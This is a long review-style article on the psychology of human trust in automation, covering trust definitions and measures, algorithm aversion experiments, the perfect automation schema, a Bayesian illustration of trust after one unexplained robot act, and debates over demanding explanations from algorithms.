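# Why people trust machines less than people, and what one unexplained decision does to trust

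## What trust in a machine means and how it is measured

Trust in automation is a field of psychology and engineering that studies when people are willing to depend on machines and whether they are right to. Its classic cases are autopilots and factory controllers. Newer work concerns autonomous systems, which are algorithms, AI models and robots that choose actions or recommendations without step-by-step human instruction.

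In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) had 82 people each play a soldier in a virtual mission. The soldier and a four-legged robot are walking to a place where a helicopter will drop supplies. The agreed route crosses a river by a bridge, and the pilot has planned the drop around that route. Partway there, the robot turns off the route without giving a reason. The river has dried up and the robot is heading for a shortcut across its bed, but the soldier cannot see the river and has to decide whether to keep following.

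Two claims recur in research on such moments. The first is that people trust machines less than they trust other people, even when both behave alike. The second is that a single unexplained act is enough to lower trust in a machine partner. A soldier's loss of faith in the robot fits both claims but doesn't establish the first, because the same soldier might have lost faith in a human scout who turned off without explanation. Either claim could be true without the other, so they need different experiments.

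### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The usual definitions of trust go back to research on people in organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Trust is needed only when the truster has something to lose. This willingness to be vulnerable distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that does not make employees more willing to bring it.

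Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the concept to machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust in it, trust shapes the intention to use it, and that intention leads to the behaviour called reliance if circumstances allow. Reliance means using the system, following it or delegating to it. Later experiments tend to merge this definition of trust with that of Mayer and colleagues, so that trust means a willingness to be vulnerable to another agent's actions in the expectation that it will help reach a goal under uncertainty.

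Perceived trustworthiness comes first in the chain. It is a person's rating of the partner, which Mayer and colleagues divided into ability, benevolence and integrity. A lack of any one can undermine trust. For example, a junior colleague may not confide in a highly skilled mentor with a spotless reputation if she doubts that the mentor cares about her. Lee and See matched each part to a property of automation. The table lists the pairs, with an item for each from the questionnaire that Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues gave their players.

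| Part | In a person | In automation | Questionnaire item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Skill and competence in the task at hand | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | The robot is "competent and effective in accomplishing its task" |
| Integrity | Adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable | Process: how the system works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | "I would characterize the robot as honest" |
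| Benevolence | Concern for the truster's interests | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether its present use fits their intent | "I believe that the robot would act in my best interest" |

The lower two rows are harder to apply to machines. A robot has no intentions towards anybody, so it is not obvious what a person reports when rating its honesty. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, acknowledge this objection but keep the human terms. They accept that trust in a machine is fundamentally different from trust between people, but argue that a view of trust with several dimensions becomes more relevant as robots gain decision authority in complex social settings. Some questionnaires avoid the problem by letting people skip any item they think makes no sense for a machine.

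### Errors, unexpected acts and choices

A trust violation is an event that lowers perceived trustworthiness, whether or not the system was at fault. Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust afterwards, such as an apology or an explanation. Most studies of trust repair have begun with a malfunction, so they leave out much of what autonomous systems do.

An error is a failure to do the task properly, such as when a sensor misses a threat. An unexpected but correct act serves the goal in a way the human did not foresee, such as when a drone swerves to avoid a collision without telling its operator. A deliberate trade-off gives up something the human values to gain something else, such as when a robot takes a fast route although a safer one was available. In a sense, a security robot also makes a trade-off if its patrols of a car park prevent break-ins but erode the privacy of everyone who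 parks there. That robot may lose people's trust even if it works exactly as its makers intended.

It can be impossible for an observer to tell a machine's error from its deliberate choice. The design of a study by Kox, Hennekens and colleagues happens to illustrate this. Participants followed a virtual partner through terrain with hidden explosives, and one went off harmlessly a few metres ahead. In one mission the partner then said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the device, and in the other it said that it had picked the quickest route because they were losing time. The explosion was the same in both missions, so participants could tell whether it resulted from an error or a choice only from the partner's explanation. The researchers expected the two explanations to affect different ratings, since a weak sensor reflects on ability while a decision to put speed before safety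 reflects on benevolence and integrity.

Those words are an explanation, a statement of why a particular decision or action occurred. Explanations are one part of transparency, which is how far a system's workings, state and reasons are open to the user. A display of battery level and position makes a robot more transparent without explaining its actions. More transparency is not always better, because a person who has to keep up with everything a robot is doing saves no effort by delegating to it.

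Experiments do not always separate explanation from transparency. In the river mission, the "high transparency" robot gave four spoken updates. Three only reported movements, such as a left turn or the approach to the river, and one gave the reason for leaving the route. The other robot was silent throughout. Any difference in trust between the groups could therefore be partly due to the movement reports rather than the explanation.

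An explanation can also lower trust in the system that gives it, by showing that the system was incapable or that it put something else ahead of the user. And it may change only how well people believe they understand a decision process (their felt understanding), not how well they actually understand it.

### Questionnaires, ratings and behaviour

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed thirty ways of measuring trust in machines. Questionnaires are the most common kind. The most cited questionnaire has twelve items and treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scales that researchers make up for a single study are even more common. These are often one question, such as "how much do you trust this system?", and nobody has checked that the answers measure what they are meant to.

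Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the twelve-item scale with one built on performance, process and purpose, and found the two only weakly related. Two studies that use different questionnaires can therefore both report that trust fell while measuring rather different things.

To measure how a single event affects trust, researchers need ratings from before and after it. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues paused the simulation at four fixed points in each mission, including one shortly before the robot's turn and one shortly after, and gave participants the same eleven items each time. Shorter methods interrupt people less. Participants can answer one question repeatedly, or report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since they were last asked. Because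 scales differ in length (the river study used seven points, the explosives study five), researchers often compare studies using Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small.

Other measures are based on what people do, sometimes with money at stake. In an economic trust game, the measure is how much a player hands to a partner, who may or may not return a share of the proceeds. In forecasting experiments, participants whose pay depends on accuracy choose whose forecast will count. Many studies involve no stakes. In a scenario study, participants read about a decision and judge it, so researchers can easily compare many situations. By the definition of Mayer and colleagues, though, people with nothing to lose are rating trustworthiness more than they are trusting.

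The weight that people give to advice is a finer measure than a yes-or-no choice. A person makes an estimate, sees advice and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when people believe it came from an algorithm than when they believe it came from a person.

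People who trust a system tend to check it less, so researchers also measure trust by recording how long people look at its display or how often they verify its output. Researchers have to interpret these measures carefully, since a task may require someone to watch a screen closely even if they trust the system.

### Why a lower rating need not mean less use

Lee and See wrote that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, but that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and dependence. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who said they trusted the automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. That result alone does not show what happens when one person's trust falls, because people may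 use rating scales differently. But Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that changed how reliable the automation was, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

Individual studies vary widely around that average. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites work in which stated trust and behaviour corresponded closely and other work in which they diverged. In one experiment it describes, people answered multiple-choice comprehension questions with help from a conversational bot, and the trust they reported differed substantially from the trust they showed in their behaviour.

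This is partly because users compare the machine with the alternative, which is often doing the job alone. Kohn and colleagues describe a measure in which users rate both their trust in the system and their self-confidence. It predicts that they will rely on the system when their trust is higher. Suppose a person rates her trust in a route planner at 8 out of 10 and her confidence in her own navigation at 4. If a bad surprise cuts her trust to 6, that is a large drop, but she will keep using the planner. If her self-confidence were 7, the same drop would lead her to stop. An operator may also trust a system but not have time to switch it on.

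Two people who accept the same recommendation may also hold very different opinions of the machine, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out, and a record of what they did would not separate them. Players in the river mission were told to stay as close to the robot as possible, which left hardly any behaviour to record. The study could therefore show whether their ratings fell, but not whether a real soldier would have stopped following the robot.

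### Why the comparison needs people

If ratings of the robot fall after its silent turn, that would support the claim that one unexplained act lowers trust in a machine. It would not show whether people trust machines less than they trust other people, because every player in that study had a robot for a partner.

The explosives study did include a group with a human partner. Of its 44 participants, 22 followed a robot and 22 followed a human soldier, through the same events and with the same two explanations. An experimenter steered both partners from another room. Participants in the human group met that person beforehand, while those in the robot group believed that the machine was acting by itself. With only 22 people in each group, however, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if d is around 0.85 or more, so the study could easily miss modestly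 lower trust in machines.

Another design gives every participant both a human and a machine adviser. Pearson and colleagues (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when a human and an automated tool recommended different routes. Trust in the tool fell as workload rose, and trust in the human rose with perceived risk. If these results are typical, the gap between trust in people and trust in machines may have to be measured separately for each task and set of conditions.

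To find out whether silence costs a machine more than it costs a person, an experiment needs four groups: a machine that explains, a silent machine, a person who explains and a silent person. The quantity of interest is a difference between differences:

(explaining machine − silent machine) − (explaining person − silent person)

where each term is the average trust in that partner after the same act. A positive result means that silence hurts the machine more. The river study filled only the two machine groups.

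### When less trust is a mistake

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is, so it should fall after a real malfunction. Lee and See drew it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Overtrust lies above the line and leads people to misuse automation. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Trust below the line is too low, and people leave useful automation idle, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

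Trusting a machine less than a person is a mistake only if the machine is at least as good. If a forecaster is right 80 percent of the time and an algorithm 70 percent, it makes sense to prefer the forecaster. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human forecaster or decision-maker to an algorithm that performs as well or better. In the first experiments on it, this preference cost participants money. Even when the machine is at least as good, the mistake may be trusting the person too much. Someone who expects 90 percent accuracy from an algorithm that delivers 90, and 95 percent from an expert who delivers 70, has judged the algorithm correctly but will still wrongly choose the expert.

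Unexpected but correct acts are harder to judge. If the riverbed is dry and the shortcut works, a soldier who loses trust in the robot trusts it less than its performance deserves. But the soldier couldn't see the riverbed and knew only that the robot had left the agreed plan without giving a reason, so some doubt was reasonable.

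## Theories of why machines are held to a different standard

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argue in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic, gets to work 20 minutes late and learns that the traffic was never that bad. She will probably shrug it off, but if her satnav had made the same mistake, she might be reluctant to use it again. The comparison is a little unfair, since the driver can give up her satnav but not her own judgement.

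Dietvorst and colleagues list seven causes that earlier writers had proposed, including a desire for perfect forecasts and a feeling that algorithms are dehumanising. They note that most of this writing rested on anecdote. But the causes lead to different predictions about when trust should fall and what should restore it, so experiments can distinguish between some of them.

### The expectation that machines are near-perfect

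*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 photographs, each shown for about three quarters of a second. Some students expected help from a computer routine, and others expected to see a previous participant's answers. Both groups were told that their aid was imperfect. Even so, students with the computer predicted that it would make only about 14 errors (93 percent accuracy), while students with the human aid predicted about 46 (77 percent).

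Researchers now call this expectation the perfect automation schema. The theory is that people know humans make mistakes but expect machines to work perfectly, so a machine's error shocks them, and they trust the machine less than a person who made the same error. According to *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, people who expect near-perfect performance also pay too much attention to a machine's errors. This may lower their trust further.

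If the theory is right, people should expect more of a machine than of a person at the start, and they should lose more trust in the machine after the same error. Equal losses of trust would count against the theory. So would finding that people initially trust the machine less, because then the error would not disappoint a high expectation.

In follow-up experiments with nearly 275 students, the same group found that students reported favouring automated aids over human ones but were more likely to neglect the automated aids. The theory could explain this mismatch.

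People also have reasons unrelated to shock for refusing a machine. In one version of the photograph task, students could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers and had to choose whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Of those who had learnt that the computer was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent still chose their own answers. When students in one of these experiments explained why they had relied on themselves, 17 percent of those with an automated aid and 44 percent of those with a human aid wrote that they felt morally obliged to, because they did not want credit for work they had not done.

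In the same task, students relied on the computer too much when its answer came first. They gave a wrong answer 27 percent of the time when the computer was wrong, but only 13 percent when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the use of a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for oneself. They distinguish it from the belief that machines perform better, and they expect that people would use a human's answer as a shortcut too.

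The most direct challenge to the theory comes from Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*. In three experiments, participants made loan decisions, assessed simulated X-rays or judged the reactivity of containers in a chemical plant. They had advice from an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert, and half of them saw the adviser make an obvious error. Participants trusted the human most in all three tasks. In the X-ray task, average trust was 83 for the human and 66 for the AI. In the loan and X-ray tasks, participants also forgave the machines as readily as they forgave the human. The researchers suggested calling this pattern an "imperfect automation schema". They took ratings only after the session, so they could not show what participants had expected beforehand. But in the loan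 task, participants trusted the human more whether or not they had seen an error, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that attributes lower trust in machines to their errors.

The two sets of results may be compatible. The human aid in the photograph task was another student, while Rieger and colleagues described theirs as an expert. When one experiment includes a human expert, an AI and a human novice, people trust the expert most and the novice least. So the starting expectation seems to depend a lot on which human the machine is compared with.

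A further problem with the theory is that high expectations may not be what makes people unforgiving. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that splits the schema into high expectations and all-or-none beliefs (that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all). The two parts correlated weakly, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how far trust fell after errors. This result needs some caution because the questionnaire is not very reliable. Answers to items that should go together often do not. If the result holds, trust after an error depends less on how well people expected the machine to perform than on what they think the error reveals about it.

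### Systematic errors and chance errors

A person can make a mistake because she is tired or distracted, and get the same problem right the next day. A simple algorithm that gets a problem wrong will get it wrong every time unless somebody changes the algorithm. People who think of errors this way will treat a machine's error as systematic and a person's as chance, so they will expect more errors from a machine after seeing one, but conclude very little from a single human mistake.

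Oddly, this theory implies that machines should sometimes keep people's trust better than humans do after a mistake. If an error has one lasting cause, a repair removes it, but nobody can repair bad luck. Sun and Cryder (2020), in *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, gave 302 people one of three hypothetical scenarios, in which an algorithm erred and made corrections, a human did the same, or neither erred. People continued to trust the algorithm after its corrections but lost confidence in the human. The near-perfection theory doesn't obviously predict this, because a corrected machine has still failed to be perfect.

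In 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants, people generalised from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalised from one person's failure to other people. The researchers traced this to a belief that AI systems are all much alike. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports the same pattern in four experiments and attributes it to the impression that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from errors. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) argue that presenting errors as chances to learn raises trust, as it should if that impression matters. Some generalising from one system to another is sensible, because two copies of the same program share their faults. But different programs from different companies may have little in common, and someone who distrusts one because another failed has gone further than the evidence.

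*To Err is (Not) Human* proposes that people learn from using computers that a wildly wrong answer is as likely as a slightly wrong one, and so expect an AI to make severe errors more often than a person would. People can hold this belief about the size of errors while also believing that a machine's errors will recur. For example, a user could expect a faulty satnav to fail again tomorrow without knowing whether it will send her one street or many miles off course.

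Researchers can test the systematic-error theory by varying what people know about the cause of a machine's error. If people are told that the cause is gone and believe it, most of their lost trust in the machine should return. If it doesn't, something other than expecting more errors must be keeping trust down.

### How far one error should move a reasonable observer

A calculation shows how large a drop these beliefs can justify. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any experiment.

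Suppose a user thinks that a machine is sound with probability 95 percent and faulty with probability 5 percent. A sound machine errs 1 percent of the time and a faulty one errs 50 percent of the time. Before she has seen it do anything, she should expect an accuracy of

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 96.6%

Then the machine errs once. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has occurred, the probability that the machine is faulty becomes

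(0.05 × 0.50) ÷ (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.025 ÷ 0.0345 ≈ 72%

After a single error, the accuracy she expects from the machine's next act falls to 63.5 percent. Errors are so rare in sound machines that this one most likely came from a faulty machine.

Now suppose she also works with a person, and thinks of that person's skill as a matter of degree. A Beta(19,1) distribution, with an average of 19 ÷ 20, or 95 percent, can describe her belief. She adds one to the first number after each success and one to the second after each error. One error therefore lowers the average to 19 ÷ 21, or about 90.5 percent. That is a drop of less than 5 percentage points, compared with 33 for the machine.

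| Stage | Probability that the machine is faulty | Expected accuracy of the machine | Expected accuracy of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any error | 5% | 96.6% | 95% |
| After one unexplained error | 72% | 63.5% | 90.5% |
| After five correct acts in a row following the error | 8% | 95.1% | 92.3% |

The last row gives a testable prediction. Someone who reasons this way should lose trust in a machine quickly and also regain it quickly, because a faulty machine would be unlikely to get five things right in a row. If trust in machines falls fast but returns slowly, as some early automation researchers expected, this reasoning cannot fully explain how people trust machines.

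The arithmetic gives the same result for a person, such as a bus driver who is either sober or drunk. The gap between machine and person comes entirely from the assumption that machines are either sound or faulty while people vary in skill, which is much the same as an all-or-none belief about automation. When that assumption is right, a large drop in trust after one event is reasonable, not a bias. But the same drop is much too large for a forecasting model that is always slightly off and never breaks, because the assumption is wrong there.

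An explanation can change the result because it changes what the event is evidence of. Take the robot that turned off the agreed route in the river mission. If robots in good working order hardly ever leave a route, the turn suggests a fault. Suppose the robot explains that the riverbed is dry, and that this establishes that a sound robot would turn off 30 percent of the time in these conditions. A faulty one still does so 50 percent of the time. The probability of a fault is now

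0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.025 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 8%

So the explanation raises trust in the robot about as much as five correct acts in a row. If robots without a fault would make the turn 80 percent of the time, the probability of a fault would drop to about 3 percent, lower than before the turn, and the surprising act would be a reason to trust the robot more.

All of this depends on the explanation being true. If the riverbed is not dry, the probability of a fault is still 72 percent, as it was before the robot spoke. A user who believes the explanation will then expect an accuracy of about 95 percent when she should expect 63.5 percent. And if a faulty robot would give the same explanation as a sound one, she learns nothing from the explanation alone. She needs some independent reason to believe it, such as a view of the river.

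Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, found that a malfunction in an automated vehicle temporarily lowered trust, which then recovered over error-free driving. Participants who had received more transparent information before the drive showed no such drop. Perhaps they already knew how a working car behaves in difficult conditions, so its behaviour was weaker evidence of a fault.

### Intentions, outcomes and what is normal

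So far, trust has meant a prediction of how well something will perform. But people also blame each other, and blame depends on what someone was trying to do. One theory is that people judge other people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

If people judge humans partly by their motives but machines only by outcomes, they should judge machines more harshly after accidents and humans more harshly after acts of ill will. For example, they would give a nurse some credit for good intentions if she gave a patient the wrong dose while trying to help, but a robot that gave the same dose would get no such credit. They would also blame a manager more for rejecting job applicants because he dislikes their ethnic group than they would blame an algorithm that rejected the same applicants without that motive. Scenario studies can test this view by describing the same harm with either a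 human or a machine causing it. If the difference in judgement had the same size and direction for accidents and acts of ill will, that would be evidence against the view.

In the explosives study, the partner blamed either a weak sensor or a decision to put speed before safety. The theory also predicts that a human partner who admits to the decision will lose more trust than a robot that gives the same reason.

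A result from experiments by Rieger and colleagues fits this view. Participants trusted human advisers more, but said they were more willing to be assessed for a loan by a machine than by a person. The researchers suggest that people want an assessor without personal bias, which would make a machine's lack of motives an advantage.

A result from Kares (2023), *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, fits less well. Some participants saw a preselection of job candidates that was mostly male, which suggested unfair bias. If people judge other people by their motives, participants should have judged human decision-makers more harshly for this. But they saw the violation no differently whether the preselection came from a human, an automated system or a combination of the two, although they trusted the fully automated system less overall. This also counts against the near-perfection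 theory, because participants did not judge the machine more harshly for its failure. However, they may not have read the male majority as a sign of prejudice, in which case the study was a poor test of the role of intentions.

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, propose that people are harsh on whichever option is not the normal one, whether human or machine, and that machines are usually the newer option. In their first study, 594 people read about a college that screened applicants. In a test, either a human officer or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 students who would fail to graduate. The researchers told some participants that human officers were the conventional choice and others that algorithms were. Participants then rated how serious and worrying the mistake was, from 1 to 6.

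When humans were the convention, the algorithm's mistake scored an average of 5.01 and the human's 4.23, a gap of 0.78. The gap shrank to 0.31 when algorithms were the convention. This suggests that convention explains much, but not all, of the harsher judgment of algorithms.

The effect may be more than a preference for the familiar. Tariq and colleagues presented an option as conventional by saying that it had been in use for ten years, that 85 percent of the industry used it, and that the system depended on it. Ten years of use is also evidence that something works. In the calculation above, participants may have started with a lower probability that the conventional option was faulty, so the same test result changed their estimate less.

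### Is it a double standard to demand more transparency of machines?

An explanation made a large difference for the robot in the calculation. Many people think that algorithmic decisions should be explained, particularly when algorithms help to decide prison terms or medical treatment. Some of these systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can give a complete and intelligible account of what caused a given output. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) asked whether it is fair to demand such an account when we do not demand it of people.

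Their argument starts from the fact that people are often wrong about why they decided something, and invent plausible reasons afterwards without noticing. In one well-known experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify choosing the face they had rejected. Most did not notice and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Yet we usually accept the reasons people give without insisting on a full account of what went on in their brains. They argue that if humans and algorithms are equally opaque, it is a double standard to accept stated reasons from humans but demand a complete causal account from algorithms. Zerilli later proposed that a machine's explanations should let us predict its decisions at least as accurately as human explanations let us predict human decisions.

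This argument is about what we should demand, so psychology alone cannot settle it. But psychology may explain part of why people and machines are treated differently. If people project their own reasoning onto others, a human decision will seem more transparent than it is.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) replied that human and machine reasons differ in ways that matter, and that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, identifies one such difference. He argues that a person who gives a reason both reports on her mind and commits herself to acting on that reason in future. If a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, and the next day hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she makes her later decisions fit the reason she gave.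 Her explanation may have been inaccurate at first, but it becomes more accurate as she acts on it.

Peters cites follow-ups to the face experiment as support. When participants chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had been tricked into defending. In a similar experiment on political opinions, people given false feedback about their own answers changed their opinions and still held the new ones a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them.

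The usual explanation systems for opaque algorithms have no counterpart to this. One common method, called LIME, makes small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. The model gives a short list of important factors, such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" for a diagnosis of flu. But the model has no influence on the algorithm it describes. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity while the explanation cites age, which correlates with ethnicity in the records. The explanation will often give the right prediction, but it will stay false until a programmer notices.

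This seems to me right as far as it goes, but it does not help everyone who wants an explanation.

The recruiter's commitment helps people who will deal with her again, because it makes her predictable. An applicant she has already rejected wants to know why, and her later consistency cannot turn a false reason into the real reason for that decision. The participants who stuck with the swapped face had also become predictable, but their reasons still did not explain their first choice.

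Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than algorithmic ones, and he knows of no study that has compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict behaviour. His argument assumes that one system makes the decision and a separate one explains it, so it would not apply in the same way to a machine that first selected a reason and then used it to constrain its actions.

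The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure explains the difference by pointing out that courts and other institutions check human reasoning and can make up for the failings of individuals, while nothing similar governs algorithms. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin questions whether algorithms need to be opaque. She argues that designers should use models simple enough to understand directly, since these are not always less accurate than opaque ones.

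If Peters is right, a machine's explanation can mislead people by sounding human. People trust a doctor's stated reason partly because they assume she will stick to it, and they may assume the same of a machine, which cannot. Peters suggests telling people that the machine's reasons do not bind it, but admits that this could also lower their trust in highly accurate systems.

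## Experiments with money at stake: choosing between an algorithm and a person

Dietvorst and colleagues tested their claim about errors with money at stake. In five studies with almost 2,400 participants, people forecast real outcomes from real data and chose whether their pay would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. The model was more accurate in every study, so anyone who chose the human could expect to earn less.

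### Betting on a model after seeing it perform

In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer in a university laboratory. For each of a series of real students, they saw eight facts, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted the student's percentile, meaning the percentage of classmates the student had outperformed. Participants also read that analysts had built a model for this task, using the same eight facts and the records of hundreds of past students.

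The researchers split participants into four groups of about 90. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learnt the right answer after each. Another made 15 forecasts of their own and learnt the right answers. A third did both, so they could compare their forecasts with the model's. The last group skipped this stage and saw no results.

Those 15 forecasts were unpaid. Ten more followed, each worth a dollar if it came within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting these, participants had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

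In two larger online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, participants instead ranked US states by how many airline passengers departed from them. They made one paid forecast, which earned a dollar if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. In another study, 354 people did the admissions task but chose between the model and a stranger from the first study, so pride in their own judgement could not affect the choice. In the remaining study, all 206 participants saw how well both they and the model performed, and the researchers varied the payment rule.

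In the first study, the model's forecasts that counted toward pay were off by about 22 percentiles on average, and participants' were off by about 27. Choosing their own forecasts over the model's cost participants 40 cents on average. The model's advantage was much larger in the airline task, where it was off by a little over 4 ranks and participants by more than 8.

The aversion appeared after people saw the model perform. Those who had not seen its forecasts were more confident in the model than in the human. In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. Watching the human, who made larger errors, did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the human. The share who chose the model was lower among people who saw both perform than among people who had not seen the model perform, by roughly 40 percentage points in the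 first study and 15 in the largest airline study. These are estimates from the paper's chi-squared statistics, assuming that between 30 and 70 percent chose the model overall.

Across the five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both the model and the human perform saw the model do better during practice. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

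People may not have judged the model too harshly. Participants in the first study also estimated how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles of the truth, and we can compare those estimates with the real rates, calculated from participants' average bonuses.

| Forecaster | Saw no forecasts | Saw only their own | Saw only the model's | Saw both | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% | about 18% |
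| Themselves | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% | about 14% |

Every group overestimated both forecasters. Watching the model lowered people's confidence in it, which brought their estimates closer to the truth, though they were still too high. People who saw both forecasters made the mistake of correcting their opinion of themselves much less.

Even that does not fully explain the bets, because people who had seen both still thought the model hit the target slightly more often. People who had seen the model rated their confidence in it and in the human about equally on a separate scale, yet most of them bet on the human. Most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human.

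The same aversion appeared when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so enjoyment of making their own forecasts can't fully explain why participants gave up 40 cents. Participants in every group also thought the model more likely than the human to be exactly right, which rules out the explanation that people want a chance of perfection and think only humans offer it. This finding also fits poorly with the idea that people reject a model because they no longer expect it to be nearly perfect.

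People's confidence in themselves clearly matters when they choose between a model's forecasts and their own. In the study that varied the payment rule, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles, an easier target than 5. They chose the model less often than the others did. They were more confident in themselves, though no less confident in the model.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

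The choice in these studies was all or nothing. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey relaxed this restriction in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people to predict the percentiles of 20 real school students on a maths test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn up to five dollars, depending on their average error.

When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it. In a third group, which could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, 73 percent did.

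In a later online experiment with 816 people, the researchers tightened the limit on how much people could change the model's forecasts. When people couldn't change the forecasts at all, 47 percent chose the model. The share was 71 percent when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent with a limit of 5, and 68 percent with a limit of 2.

A change of 2 percentiles hardly matters when the model is typically off by 17.5. Someone who thought she could easily beat the model would gain almost nothing from adjusting it that little. So inaccuracy can't be the only reason people refused the fixed model. They also seem to dislike committing to a forecast they can't adjust, and a little control is enough to change their minds. People who could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only about 5 on average.

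In an airline version of the experiment with 1,040 people, 77 percent of those who could overrule ten forecasts chose the model, but this group forecast no better than people with the all-or-nothing choice. Some of them chose the model and then changed its forecasts so much that they lost the benefit of using it.

A fourth experiment is more relevant to trust after an error. The researchers gave 818 people a method for making ten forecasts, then told them how far off the forecasts were. People who had to use the model unchanged became less satisfied with the process and less confident in it. People who could adjust the forecasts did not, even though their results were slightly worse. In the next round, 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. Some control over a system may therefore protect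 trust in it when it is wrong.

None of these experiments offered forecasts from another person. People might be just as reluctant to accept 20 forecasts from a colleague if they couldn't change any of them. If so, the reluctance has little to do with machines.

### The belief that algorithms do not learn from mistakes

In the bets on admissions and airlines, participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven studies on the second belief. Most measured only stated trust, but participants in two studies, and half of those in a third, believed their choice had real consequences.

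The unpaid studies showed that people believe algorithms are worse than humans at learning from mistakes, and that trust varies with this belief. In one study, 200 people read about either a psychologist or an algorithm that assessed personality with 80 percent accuracy. They rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.77 out of 7 and the algorithm's at 4.48, and trusted the psychologist slightly more. In another study, of 400 people, some read that accuracy had risen from 60 to 70 to 80 percent over the year. This raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00, about the same as trust in the psychologist. The same history made no difference to trust in the psychologist, perhaps because people already assumed that a person would improve.

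300 people chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm would assess another participant's personality. They believed that choosing the more accurate one would enter them in a lottery for a dollar, though the researchers paid everyone afterwards. When participants were told nothing about the algorithm's record, 26.7 percent chose it. When they read that it was right 80 percent of the time, 50.5 percent chose it, and when they read that it had improved to 80 percent, 66.3 percent chose it.

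The first of those increases is odd if errors drive people away from algorithms, since participants chose this one more often after learning that it was wrong a fifth of the time. One possible reason is that they had expected it to be right less than 80 percent of the time. The admissions model, by contrast, hit its target far less often than people had imagined. People's choices may depend on whether an algorithm's record is better or worse than they expected. Participants were also given no record for the psychologist in any of the three conditions, so some may have preferred the algorithm because they knew more about it.

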